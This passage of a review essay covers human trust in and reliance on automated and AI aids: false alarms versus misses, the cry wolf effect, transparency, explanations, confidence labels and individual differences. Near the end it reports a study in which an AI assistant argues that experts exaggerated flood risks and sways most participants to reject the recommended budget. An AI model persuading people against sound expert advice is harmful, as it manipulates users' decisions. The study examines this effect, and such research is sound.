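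This result supports Meyer's proposal that each kind of error mainly affects one behaviour. It does not rule out a smaller effect on the other behaviour, because it compares two faulty aids with each other. Dixon and colleagues found the same pattern in one of their comparisons. When the aid was correctly silent, students agreed with it 92% of the time if it was prone to false alarms and 82% of the time if it was prone to misses, although false alarms had also reduced reliance.

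Because both kinds of error reduce trust similarly, a trust questionnaire can miss differences in how people use an aid. Two groups may report equal trust even though one has begun to ignore alarms and the other to watch for missed faults. Yamani reports that trust helped explain the effect of errors on compliance but not on reliance.

People may also react to small differences in how often silences are right. Schuler describes an experiment by Nina Gérard and Dietrich Manzey in which blind compliance fell by about 25% when the share of correct alarms dropped from 90% to 70%. Blind reliance fell as much when the share of correct silences dropped only from 98% to 93%. Gérard and Manzey concluded that people are more sensitive to misses. But the share of wrong alarms tripled, from 10% to 30%, and the share of wrong silences rose three and a half times, from 2% to 7%. People who attend to how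 often the system is wrong could therefore be about equally sensitive to false alarms and misses.

One machine's errors can also affect trust in other machines. Jackson (2026), in *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, had people monitor two drones at once and found that an unreliable drone lowered their trust in, and use of, a perfectly reliable one. Muir and Moray had found that distrust did not spread between independent components of their pasteurisation plant. Two drones may seem more alike than two parts of a plant, so people may be readier to judge one by the other.

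### Errors on easy tasks

People also react more strongly to an aid's error when they could easily have got the answer right themselves. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006), cited by Wickens and Colcombe, reported that an aid's failures on tasks people find easy undermine trust in it. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) also lists task difficulty among the factors that affect how much people depend on automation.

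One reason may be that people notice these errors more often. Suppose two navigation systems each give 100 easy recommendations, such as avoiding a street with a barrier across it, and 100 hard ones, such as choosing the faster of two motorways. System A gets 10 of each wrong, while system B gets 20 hard ones wrong and no easy ones. Both are 90% accurate. If drivers notice every easy error but only a fifth of the hard ones, they will see 12 errors from A and 4 from B. They will probably trust B more, even though A is right more often on the hard choices, where they need help.

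Drivers may also reason that a system that can't avoid a closed street can hardly be trusted with a difficult choice. That inference is reasonable about a person but less safe about a machine, because what is easy for people may be hard for the machine. A system that estimates traffic from drivers' phones may have no data on a barrier that went up an hour ago but still be good at comparing two busy motorways.

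### The cry wolf effect

After many false alarms, people respond slowly or not at all, which researchers call the *cry wolf effect*. In Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, a resident of the town of Carnation says a warning siren has sounded falsely so often that she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real.

Ignoring alarms can be dangerous, but it can also be rational. In the factory example, a worker who acts on all 140 alarms will rework 95 good containers to catch 45 faulty ones. If the worker can't check the containers, acting on every alarm is worthwhile only if letting a faulty container through costs more than about 2.1 times as much as reworking a good one. A leaking container of acid would easily meet that condition, but one with a crooked label might not.

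Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, studied the effect in four experiments in which 256 people ran a simulated chemical plant. Participants did sums to order supplies while an alarm system inspected containers of the product. In every condition, the system caught 80% of faulty containers and raised false alarms for 40% of good ones. Manzey and colleagues varied the share of alarms that were correct from 10% to 90% by changing only how common faults were. Participants gained two points for each correct decision and lost two for each wrong one, so misses and false alarms carried the same penalty.

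In the first experiment, 56 people had to decide whether to respond to alarms without being able to check them. People whose alarms were right only 10% of the time ended up responding to about 16% of them, while those whose alarms were right 70% or 90% of the time responded to almost all. Of the 35 people whose alarms were right at most half the time, 16 ignored more than nine in ten. Because the penalties for missing a real alarm and responding to a false one were equal, ignoring alarms was a good strategy when fewer than half were right, and it also left more time for the sums.

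In the second experiment, another 80 people could check an image that always showed whether a container was faulty. Each check took about eight seconds, during which they could not do their sums. The cry wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when 90% of alarms were false, most people checked nearly every one, and the correct decision followed 98% of alarms. When 70% of alarms were correct, people followed more of them without checking, and the correct decision followed 82%.

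This checking took time, and people completed about 61 orders on average when at most half of the alarms were right, compared with 75 in the first experiment. They also accepted a 10% risk of reworking a good container more readily than a 10% risk of passing a faulty one, although the penalties were equal. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the chemical plant story may have made misses seem worse, or that people would rather err by acting on an alarm than by ignoring it.

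Almost doubling the time needed to check an alarm, to about 14 seconds, had little effect, but adding a third task had more. When only 10% of alarms were right, 3 of the 12 people given the third task ignored more than 90% of alarms, even though they could check them. An option to check is therefore likely to help less in a busy control room, where operators have little time to use it. The students also worked in sessions of only about 15 minutes, and people might check less diligently over a whole shift.

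Manzey and colleagues recommend clear orders to respond to every alarm when alarms cannot be checked and a miss would be much worse than a false alarm. Airlines already have such a rule for the cockpit system that warns pilots of a possible collision with another aircraft.

### Probability matching

Some people follow about the share of alarms they expect to be right, rather than following or ignoring nearly all of them. This is called *probability matching*. Suppose 70% of alarms are right and a worker who can't check them follows 70% at random. The worker will correctly follow 49% of all alarms (0.7 × 0.7) and correctly ignore 9% (0.3 × 0.3), for a total of 58% correct responses. If the worker followed every alarm, 70% of responses would be correct.

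More generally, if a share *p* of alarms is right, matching gives a success rate of *p*² + (1 − *p*)². This is a weighted average of the success rates for always following (*p*) and always ignoring (1 − *p*), so it can't exceed the better of the two. If half the alarms are right, all three strategies have a success rate of 50%.

The same applies when people choose between an aid's judgement and their own. In the earlier commuting example, the driver would be right on 70% of mornings by always following the navigation system and on 60% by always using their own judgement. If they followed the system on a random 70% of mornings and their own judgement on the rest, they would be right on only 67%.

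Early research suggested that matching was common. In a 1995 study by James Bliss and colleagues, most participants responded to about the same share of alarms as were correct, and only about 10% followed or ignored all of them. Manzey and colleagues also found average response rates that looked like matching when at most half of the alarms were right. But a group can average a 50% response rate without anyone matching, if half the people follow every alarm and half ignore every alarm. Across all conditions in Manzey's first experiment, 35 of the 56 participants followed or ignored at least 90% of alarms.

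Even the participants who mixed their responses tended to follow more alarms than matching would predict. When 30% of alarms were true, the five people who mixed their responses followed 47% on average. Without a way to tell true alarms from false ones, they could expect to be right about 51% of the time, compared with 70% if they had ignored every alarm. Manzey and colleagues think such people were reluctant to dismiss alarms altogether and wanted a compromise.

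Schuler notes that researchers disagree over whether matching is a limitation of human thinking or a sophisticated response to uncertainty. The calculations above assume that people cannot tell which alarms are true, that both errors cost the same and that reliability is constant. If a worker can hear that a machine sounds rough, it makes sense to follow some alarms and not others. And if a navigation system's reliability can change during use, a driver who occasionally stays on the usual road may lose a few minutes but can find out whether the system's routes are still better.

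## How transparency changes trust and use

A driver who knows that a navigation system is right 70% of the time still can't tell which recommendations are wrong. Designers try to help by making systems more *transparent*, so that people can see a system's aims, its reasoning, the outcomes it predicts and how uncertain those predictions are. Greater transparency can raise trust, match trust more closely to the system's reliability, or lead to better decisions, but one of these effects can occur without the others.

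### Trust, calibration and decisions

Suppose the system picks the faster of two roads on 70 mornings out of 100. The driver expects it to be right on only 55, but still follows every recommendation because they expect to do worse alone.

An attractive live map might raise the driver's expectation from 55 to 90. The driver would then overtrust the system by 20 points instead of undertrusting it by 15. A line of text stating the system's record might raise the expectation to 70, which would calibrate the driver's trust. Neither display would change any decision, because the driver was already following every recommendation.

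A list of the road closures in the system's data might help the driver more. If the driver noticed that a closure was missing from the list on 10 of the 30 mornings when the system was wrong, and took the other road, they would be right on 80 mornings instead of 70, while their trust in the system could stay at 55.

*Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) reports similar splits in two experiments. Students decided whether to close a school, which was the right choice if at least 6 inches of snow fell. An automated forecast pointed to the right decision 70% of the time for some students and 90% for others. Each student saw some forecasts with raw weather data and some without.

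In the first experiment (202 students analyzed), the data always matched the forecast, so they could not reveal an error. Seeing the data raised students' trust in individual forecasts by about half a point on a six-point scale but made their decisions less accurate. In the second experiment (161 students), the data matched the snow that later fell, so a student who read them perfectly could have spotted every error. Trust rose again, but students followed the forecasts less often, and their accuracy did not clearly change. The extra forecasts they rejected must therefore have been right about as often as wrong. In both experiments, more than half of the students believed the forecasts with data were more accurate, although both types were equally reliable.

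### Levels of transparency

Many experiments use the *situation awareness-based agent transparency model*, which Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, traces it partly to Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which people perceive what is around them, understand it and predict what will happen next. The model also draws on Lee and See's purpose, process and performance. It has three levels, each including the ones before it.

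| Level | What the display adds | Example from a navigation system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Aims and actions | Leave at exit 14 to reach work as early as possible. |
| 2 | Reasoning | Traffic is stationary beyond exit 14. The valley road is clear and has no reported closures. |
| 3 | Projected outcomes and uncertainty | Arrival is at 8:42 by the valley road or 8:55 by the motorway. The valley road has a 70% chance of being faster, because rain may slow it. |

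At level 1, the driver can check whether the system's aim matches their own. A driver who wants to save fuel would see that it does not. At level 2, a driver who passed roadworks on the valley road last night can see that the system has not accounted for them. At level 3, the driver can decide whether saving 13 minutes is worth the risk of a delay in the rain.

The model classifies information without implying that people do best when they see all of it. In the five early experiments that Bhaskara reviewed, people generally performed better when they could see an automated agent's reasoning, but in some cases performed worse when the display added more information. The effects on trust were inconsistent. In one experiment, trust rose only when the display included uncertainty, while in another it rose when the display showed reasoning but not when it also showed uncertainty.

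### Experiments with uncrewed vehicles

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 undergraduates chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. The better vehicle depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect it. The weight of each factor varied by mission, and conditions such as rain also mattered. An automated aid recommended one vehicle, and students had 25 seconds to accept the recommendation or pick the other. The aid was right on 75% of missions. On the rest, it left out a relevant condition or miscalculated its effect.

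On half of the missions, students saw only how the aid weighted the three factors, which roughly matches level 1. On the other half, they also saw its calculations and projected outcomes for both vehicles, which covers all three levels. If the aid had overlooked rain, the rain symbol was missing from its graph, so a careful student could find the error. The aid also made harmless errors in 10% of the cases where its choice was right, so students who rejected every recommendation with a visible error would have rejected some correct ones.

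| | Less transparency | More transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Average time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 2.41 | 2.60 |

These rates imply that students were right on about 82.5% of missions with less transparency and 86.5% with more. Nearly all of the gain came from accepting more correct recommendations. With more transparency, students still failed to reject 27% of the wrong ones, even though the display contained the evidence against them. In signal detection terms, they became better at distinguishing correct from wrong recommendations (d′ rose from 1.81 to 2.15) but also more biased towards agreeing.

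In practice missions without the aid, students were right about 83% of the time and took about 14 seconds. The less transparent aid therefore seems to have saved time without making decisions more accurate. This comparison is rough because there were only 20 practice missions, all at the start.

For 67 of the students, the aid also labelled each recommendation "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". The labels were accurate, with recommendations right 90% of the time under the higher label and 60% under the lower one. But they had no overall effect on accuracy, speed, workload or trust, and did not make transparency more useful. Students were more willing to agree with recommendations that had the higher label. They accepted 91% of the correct ones, compared with 87% under the lower label, but rejected only 64% of the wrong ones, compared with 74%. The labels therefore did not clearly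 help students tell which recommendations were wrong.

One reason may be that even the "somewhat confident" recommendations were right more often than not, so a student with no other information should have followed them all. Confidence information did make pilots less likely to follow wrong advice in McGuirl and Sarter's 2006 experiment on responses to icing. But Tatasciore and colleagues point out that low-confidence advice there was right only 25% of the time, and high-confidence advice 89% of the time. If there were two options and half of the advice was low-confidence, rejecting all of that half instead of following it would raise accuracy from 57% to 82%. With the labels in the vehicle experiment, the same strategy would lower accuracy from 75% to 65%.

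Tatasciore and Loft (2025), in *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice*, used similar missions to test feedback on trust. If a participant's trust was inappropriate, a message told them to take their time and check the display carefully, but didn't show them what to look for. More transparency again made participants faster, more accurate and more trusting, but the feedback did not improve accuracy, either alone or with transparency.

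Recommendations may discourage people from checking information. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025), another experiment with uncrewed vehicles, varied recommendations and additional information separately. Participants were worse at judging whether the information was accurate when they also received a recommendation. But the additional information significantly improved their choices only when it came with a recommendation. Removing recommendations might therefore make people more careful without improving their decisions.

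### Why the reviews disagree

Reviews of the evidence differ on how much transparency helps. A 2022 review by van de Merwe and colleagues described 17 experiments without calculating an average effect. According to Short, the review found that transparency improved performance overall, although more transparency was not always better. Some experiments found no gain in accuracy, but none found a statistically significant loss.

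*Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023) reports that transparency increased trust and dependence, with average effect sizes of 0.81 and 0.45, and reduced errors, with an average effect size of 0.99. By a common rule of thumb, 0.8 is a large effect. Sargent and colleagues also separated routine tasks from those in which the automation failed. During failures, when people most need to notice a problem, transparency increased dependence more than in routine tasks (0.92 compared with 0.22) and reduced errors less (0.44 compared with 1.02).

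In *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, Rajabiyazdi (2023) identified 46 suitable experiments, 30 of which measured task performance. Because the experiments differed so much, Rajabiyazdi grouped them by how many types of information the display added. In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi reports that the ten experiments in one comparison, which added a single type, are not enough to conclude that transparency improves performance on average.

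This is not evidence that transparency has no effect. Suppose its true effect on performance averages 0.3 but varies between systems with a standard deviation of 0.4, and each experiment measures it with a standard error of 0.3. Ten experiments would typically give a 95% confidence interval for the average of about 0 to 0.6. With 81 experiments, the number Rajabiyazdi gives for Sargent and colleagues, the interval would be about 0.2 to 0.4. Only the larger analysis would clearly find an average benefit, but in both cases transparency would worsen performance in about 23% of systems.

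Sargent and colleagues found such a large reduction in errors that the number of experiments probably doesn't explain the whole disagreement. They defined transparency broadly, including confidence ratings and raw data, and counted increases from one level to another. A display that adds several kinds of information may have a larger effect than the single additions in Rajabiyazdi's comparison.

The apparent benefit of transparency also depends on which outcome a reviewer records. The 2024 vehicle experiment found a clear benefit in how often people accepted correct recommendations, but none in how often they rejected wrong ones. Overall accuracy combines the two, so it also depends on how often the aid is right. If a display makes people 5 percentage points more likely to accept any recommendation, right or wrong, their accuracy rises by 4 points when the aid is right 90% of the time and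 does not change when it is right half the time.

Averages may also be too high if researchers are less likely to publish experiments that find no benefit. Rajabiyazdi had not yet assessed this risk or the quality of the experiments, and some publications did not report the data a meta-analysis needs. In Rajabiyazdi's own experiment, 24 chemical engineering students judged the condition of hydraulic components with a machine-learning aid. Rajabiyazdi found no evidence that showing the reasons for the aid's output improved reliance or performance, but an experiment this small could easily miss a modest effect.

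The evidence gives more support to testing each display than to a general rule that transparency improves performance. Tatasciore and colleagues note that studies of experts, including ship navigators, have generally found improvements too, so the benefits are not limited to students.

### Explanations of AI advice

AI systems can explain their answers in ordinary language, which may be an easy way to provide level 2 transparency. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier research in which explanations made people more likely to accept AI recommendations but did not improve performance more than confidence estimates alone did.

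An experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a pattern much like that in the vehicle missions. Explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that may be due to chance. The overall score for appropriate reliance rose by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but this did not mean people caught more errors.

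A high score can be misleading. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes that people who accept everything an accurate system suggests may perform well without telling correct advice from incorrect.

Explanations can also leave people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered difficult questions alone, then saw an AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after the answer and 48.8% after the explanation, while their confidence increased. They knew the AI had been right about 76% of the time, so they would probably have done much better by always adopting its answer. In a smaller study of nurse scheduling with 16 participants, *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), explanations made no clear difference to how many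 AI suggestions people accepted.

An explanation helps people catch errors only if it tends to look different when the answer is wrong. Suppose an AI is right on 75 of 100 questions with two possible answers, and that 90% of its explanations sound plausible whether the answer is right or wrong. When an explanation sounds plausible, the chance that the answer is right is still 75%. If 90% of explanations for right answers sound plausible but only 30% of those for wrong answers do, a plausible explanation raises the chance to 90% and an implausible one lowers it to 30%. A user who chose the other answer whenever the explanation sounded implausible would be right on 85 questions.

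A navigation system might justify a detour by stating that traffic on the valley road is light. This explanation could sound equally convincing whether the recommendation is right or wrong, so it may just make a wrong one more persuasive. If the explanation instead listed the bridge on the route, a driver could catch the error, but only if they knew the bridge had closed overnight and had time to act on that knowledge.

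*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites earlier evidence that explanations improve reliance more when they show where and why an AI might fail than when they describe its reasoning in general terms. In the paper's own question-answering experiment, the AI's stated confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched answers, and the effect of confidence depended substantially on the quality of the explanation.

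Giving people the underlying evidence may encourage more independent judgement. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the more often people used the AI's explanations, the more they reported relying on it, while the more often they used the evidence, the less they reported relying on it. These are correlations, so people who already doubted the AI may have been more inclined to check the evidence.

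### Stated confidence and limitations

Confidence labels work well when they separate right answers from wrong ones. In the 2026 study *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle alone and could change their answer after seeing advice from a simulated AI, which was right on half of the puzzles. When correct advice came with high confidence or wrong advice with low confidence, accuracy rose by 20 percentage points over people's first answers. When the labels were reversed, it rose by only 2 points.

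Misleading confidence labels did harm in two ways. People were more likely to abandon a correct answer when wrong advice was labeled high-confidence. When correct advice was labeled low-confidence, most people whose first answer was wrong did not accept the advice.

The 20-point gain is larger than most well-calibrated systems could be expected to achieve. Fregosi and colleagues assessed calibration one answer at a time, so they counted any correct answer with low confidence as miscalibrated. By that standard, 35 of every 100 recommendations in the 2024 vehicle experiment were miscalibrated, because 30 were correct but had the lower label and 5 were wrong but had the higher label. Yet those labels exactly matched the aid's average accuracy. An aid that was right 75% of the time and labelled every recommendation "75% confident" would also be perfectly calibrated, but its labels would not help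 users identify the wrong recommendations.

More detailed uncertainty information can have unwanted effects. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared ways of marking uncertainty in a language model's answers. Marking uncertain *tokens*, the words or parts of words a model produces, made people agree with the AI more without helping them detect errors. Marking uncertain relations within an answer led people to open fewer links and do fewer web searches. They also reported relying more on the AI, including its uncertainty information, so the markings may have replaced independent checks.

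A general warning about an AI's limitations seems to have less effect than information about a particular answer. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, showed 418 people in the UK an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Participants first received one of five introductions, one of which warned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the AI's prediction. Compared with an introduction that gave no examples, this warning had small and inconsistent effects on trust in individual predictions. It had no clear effect on overall trust in the AI once the researchers accounted for earlier differences between participants.

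Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introductions. The set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in how well people's trust in individual predictions was calibrated, while the introductions explained about 3%. But they measured calibration as the distance between a person's trust and the AI's performance, which differed between sets of cases, so even people who gave the same trust rating would have appeared better or worse calibrated depending on the cases they saw. For the trust ratings themselves, the cases explained about 6% of the variation and the introductions about 5%. Participants only rated the predictions, so the experiment can't show whether the warning would have helped anyone decide when to see a doctor.

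## How users differ in trust

Two people can see the same recommendations, errors and explanations from a system and still trust it differently. Characteristics such as age, training and personality may affect how much a person trusts the system at first, how they interpret new evidence about it, and how much their trust changes when its performance changes.

### Three ways a characteristic can act

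Suppose a navigation system is right on 70% of mornings. Before using it, one driver expects it to be right 80% of the time and another expects 40%, and each gives this expectation the same weight as ten mornings of experience. If the system is right on seven of the first ten mornings, the drivers then expect 75% and 55%. After 90 mornings at the same rate, they expect 71% and 67%. The gap falls from 40 points to 20 and then to 4, because initial trust matters less as evidence accumulates.

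A difference in how people interpret evidence does not fade like this. Suppose two drivers both start by expecting the system to succeed 70% of the time, but one blames a third of its errors on bad luck and counts those mornings as successes. Over 100 mornings, this driver will count 80 successes and the other 70. The gap between their expectations will approach 10 points as they keep using the system.

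Drivers may also differ in how much their trust changes with a system's reliability. If an update cuts reliability from 90% to 50%, one driver's trust might fall from 90 to 55 and another's only from 75 to 70. Both average 72.5, so a study that averaged each driver's trust across reliable and unreliable systems would not show the difference.

### Propensity to trust

Propensity to trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust machines, which Hoff and Bashir call dispositional trust. In one common questionnaire, people rate six statements from 1 to 5, such as "I usually trust machines until there is a reason not to". Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, gave it to 475 online workers. Their average score was 3.92, so on average they leaned towards trusting machines.

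Other questionnaires ask about trust in people, for example whether most experts are honest about the limits of their knowledge. *Do you still trust me?* (Gibson, Alarcon and colleagues, 2020) cites evidence that questions about automation predict trust in automation better than more general questions do. A person's tendency to trust is only partly stable. Lee and See report that people's scores on an early scale of trust in people correlated at 0.56 with their scores seven months later.

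When researchers ask about trust matters as much as how they word the questions. Merritt and Ilgen (2008), in *Not all trust is created equal*, asked students the same trust questions before and after they used an automatic screener to look for weapons in X-ray images of luggage. They call the earlier answers dispositional trust and the later ones history-based trust, and found that the two related differently to other variables. Students could answer only from general expectations until they had seen how the screener performed.

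Propensity to trust should therefore matter most at the start, as in the example of the drivers who expected 80% and 40%. Gibson and colleagues cite experimental evidence that propensity affects how trustworthy people find automation before they use it, but not after extended use. Its influence may last, however, in people who avoid the system, because they see little of how it performs.

Gibson and colleagues' experiment suggests that people's propensity to trust can also affect how their trust changes. They had 49 students lend real money over six rounds to a partner who collected boxes in a virtual maze. The partner was a robot for some students and a person for others. It repaid what it had promised in the first three rounds, broke its promise in the next two and kept it in the last. On average, trust ratings rose by 0.27 points per round at first and fell by 1.06 after the first broken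 promise. Students' propensity to trust other people predicted how their ratings changed. But the sample was small, and the analysis covered ratings of trust and suspicion, not the amounts students lent.

Evidence that propensity affects behaviour is weaker. Merritt and colleagues asked people to imagine being very busy while using automation, such as the autopilot of a full passenger jet, and to say how often they would monitor it. People with a higher propensity to trust machines said they would monitor it slightly less often, but propensity accounted for only about 2% of the variation in answers.

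### Complacency potential

In human factors, complacency means monitoring automation too little. In the early 1990s, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman developed a questionnaire to measure *complacency potential*, a person's tendency to become complacent. Many of its items measure favourable attitudes to particular machines, such as the belief that automatic landing systems have made flying safer.

Singh and colleagues (1993), in *Individual-Differences in Monitoring Failures of Automation*, had 24 non-pilots do three simulated flight tasks at once. Participants did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The system's reliability was either constant or varied over time. Lee and See report that when reliability was constant, people with high complacency potential detected more of the automation's failures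 (53.4%) than people with low complacency potential (18.7%).

Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at judging when to trust. In research on trust between people, those with a high propensity to trust were no more gullible than others and were better at predicting whether someone was trustworthy. If the same were true of automation, people with high complacency potential would monitor a poor system more closely than others do and a good system less closely. A detection rate measured at only one level of reliability can't show whether they adjust their monitoring.

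Other results count against this explanation. Among the high scorers in Singh and colleagues' experiment, those with higher complacency potential tended to detect fewer failures (a correlation of −0.42). *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) describes a 2001 experiment by Lawrence Prinzel and colleagues in which 40 students did similar tasks in two 40-minute sessions. Those who scored above the median for complacency potential did worse at both monitoring and tracking.

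The surprising result may be due to chance. If half of the 24 participants had a system with constant reliability, and half of those scored high, each percentage averages only six people. If individual detection rates had a standard deviation of 30 points, the difference between two groups of six would have a standard error of about 17 points, so a gap of 35 points would be only about two standard errors. The correlation of −0.42 is also uncertain. If it comes from 12 people, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.80 to 0.20. Prinzel (2002), in *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*, describes Singh and colleagues' experiment as showing a modest relationship between complacency potential and monitoring.

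The results may also conflict because the questionnaire measures liking for automation more than willingness to leave it unwatched. Merritt and colleagues compared 12 of its items with several other scales.

| Scale | What a high score means | Correlation with intended monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity to trust machines | Trusts machines in general | −0.15 |
| Complacency potential | Thinks well of particular kinds of automation | −0.08 |
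| High expectations | Expects automation to be nearly always right | −0.25 |
| All-or-none beliefs | Thinks a machine that errs is broken | −0.09 |
| New monitoring scale | Sees little need to watch automation | −0.38 |

Complacency potential correlated at 0.54 with propensity to trust machines but hardly at all with intended monitoring. Merritt and colleagues' new scale correlated more strongly with intended monitoring, probably in part because its items are almost the same as the questions about intended monitoring. Neither set of answers measures how often people would actually monitor the automation.

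In the 2001 experiment, complacency potential also correlated at 0.60 with proneness to boredom and at 0.71 with everyday lapses of attention, such as failing to notice road signs. The high scorers may therefore have monitored badly because their attention wandered, whatever they thought of the automation. *An Examination of Individual Differences in Monitoring for Automation Failures* (DeVries, 2001), a thesis by one of Prinzel's co-authors, examines the same three traits and also concludes that personality affects complacency, but it probably describes the same experiment and so adds little independent support.

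### Expecting machines to be perfect

Some people expect automation to be nearly perfect, which researchers call the *perfect automation schema*. This expectation could change how people interpret an error. If a navigation system makes a driver late, a driver who thinks such systems are sometimes wrong may dismiss the error, while one who thinks they are always right may conclude that this one is broken. Merritt and colleagues report that the researchers who proposed the idea observed that people with a stronger schema lost more trust after errors.

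Later work divided the schema into high expectations and all-or-none beliefs, and only all-or-none beliefs predicted how much trust people lost. In Merritt and colleagues' survey, however, only high expectations were clearly related to how much people intended to monitor the automation, and they explained about 6% of the variation. The part of the schema that predicts a change in reported trust may therefore not be the part that affects behaviour.

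The questionnaire is also unreliable. The two parts correlated at 0.05 and 0.38 in earlier samples but at 0.60 in this survey, and people's answers to the items within each part were not very consistent. Few people seem to hold the schema strongly, since average scores on both parts were about 2.7 out of 5, below the midpoint.

### Expertise and training

Experiments that Victor Riley published in 1996 do not support the idea that experts' trust follows automation's performance more closely because they have seen more of it succeed and fail. Students sorted characters into letters and numbers while keeping a drifting marker on target, and could leave the sorting to an automated system that was right either 50% or 90% of the time. Gawron reports that about 35% of them used it under normal conditions and 50% when they were busier. The share did not fall after the automation failed. In a follow-on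 experiment, a third of pilots kept using the automation the whole time it was failing.

Lee and See conclude from Riley's work that pilots trusted and relied on automation more than students did. But pilots differ from students in age, how airlines select them and how often they use automation, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training. Heavier use also doesn't show better judgement if people keep using a system while it is failing. Merritt and colleagues note that researchers have observed complacency in both experts and novices.

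### Age and military culture

According to Pak and colleagues, only 8 of the 127 studies that Hoff and Bashir reviewed examined ageing. Those studies tended to find that older adults complied with and relied on automation more than younger adults did. A common explanation is that declining working memory makes the automation's faults harder to notice.

Pak and colleagues compared 146 people, who were students, cadets at the US Military Academy or older adults living independently. Each person read 16 short stories about a machine. In one story, a pacemaker adjusted correctly to its owner's activity, and in another, a weather radio warned a rancher about a storm more than 500 miles away. The machines were consumer electronics or were used in banking, transport or health care. Half the machines only gave information, and half made decisions or acted on them. After each story, people rated from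 1 to 7 whether the character should trust the technology.

| | Students | Cadets | Older adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average age | 18.8 | 19.5 | 70.5 |
| Trust when the machine worked | 5.6 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Trust when the machine failed | 3.5 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| Trust when the machine gave information | 4.5 | 5.8 | 5.0 |
| Trust when the machine decided or acted | 4.6 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Complacency potential, from 16 to 80 | 51.5 | 51.6 | 50.6 |

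The groups differed little in average trust. Older adults averaged 5.0 and students 4.6, a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation. They differed much more in how their trust responded to performance. Students trusted machines that worked 2.1 points more than machines that failed, while cadets and older adults made no clear distinction. After accounting for other factors, Pak and colleagues found that group alone explained 7% of the variation in trust, while group differences in the effect of reliability explained 57%. Complacency potential was almost the same in all three groups, so it did not indicate this difference.

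Declining memory can't explain the cadets' ratings. It is also a doubtful explanation for the older adults', because each story described the failure in writing and readers had no time limit. Pak and colleagues suggest that cadets treat automation as a teammate and that military culture requires trust in teammates and authority. But the cadets also gave by far the lowest ratings to machines that made decisions, which does not look like deference. Pak and colleagues suggest that cadets may have met such machines in combat training, where errors are more serious.

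Ignoring a failure in these stories is not necessarily complacent, because each story describes a single outcome, and one false storm warning is weak evidence of how often a radio is right. The older adults may have treated the failure as an isolated error, and the students may have overreacted. The machines that worked and those that failed were also different devices. For example, one of the health stories about automatic action concerned a pacemaker and the other an insulin pump, so opinions about the devices could have influenced the apparent effect of reliability.

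The type of technology mattered more than age did. Older adults rated transport technology 6.3 on average and health technology 3.8, while students rated them 5.0 and 4.0. Older people may therefore be more trusting of automation in cars but not in medical devices. These ratings are only opinions about what a character should do, so they can't show whether any of the groups would rely on the machines.

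### National culture

Lee and See describe a survey of 1,136 Japanese and 501 American respondents in which the Americans were more trusting of people in general and the Japanese placed more value on exchanges based on personal relationships. These differences might affect how much people initially trust an unfamiliar machine, but the survey was about trust in people, so it can't show how large any effect would be.

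Lee and See also report that differences in social trust between countries accounted for more than 64% of the variation in internet adoption. Countries with more social trust may also be richer or have better networks, which could explain some of this relationship. The pattern across countries also need not hold for individuals, so a person who trusts their neighbours may still refuse to follow a navigation system.

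### Personality

Personality has small and inconsistent effects. In *The Effects of Person and Machine Characteristics on Operator Use and Monitoring*, Drzakowski (2005) gave 253 students a luggage-screening task much like Merritt and Ilgen's. They could choose whether to use the automatic screener and whether to overrule it. Their trust in the screener and their feelings about it affected both use and monitoring, but extraversion and conscientiousness had no significant effect on either. Singh and colleagues also found no relationship between extraversion and monitoring. People who felt more energetic did detect more failures at first when the automation's reliability was constant, but energy can be a passing state as well as a trait.

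A recent experiment with an AI assistant suggests that a trait can even have opposite relationships with trust and behaviour. In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), 407 people in the UK decided whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended for the risks of a flood barrier in a fictional city. An AI assistant then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and people decided again. Between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget now rejected it, depending on the assistant's style.

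More agreeable people reported slightly more trust in the assistant's competence (standardised coefficient 0.14) but were slightly less likely to side with it in their final decision (−0.14). Yazan and colleagues suggest that agreeable people may have stayed closer to the experts' view. More conscientious people also reported slightly more trust (0.19), but conscientiousness had no clear direct relationship with the decision.

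### AI literacy and experience with AI

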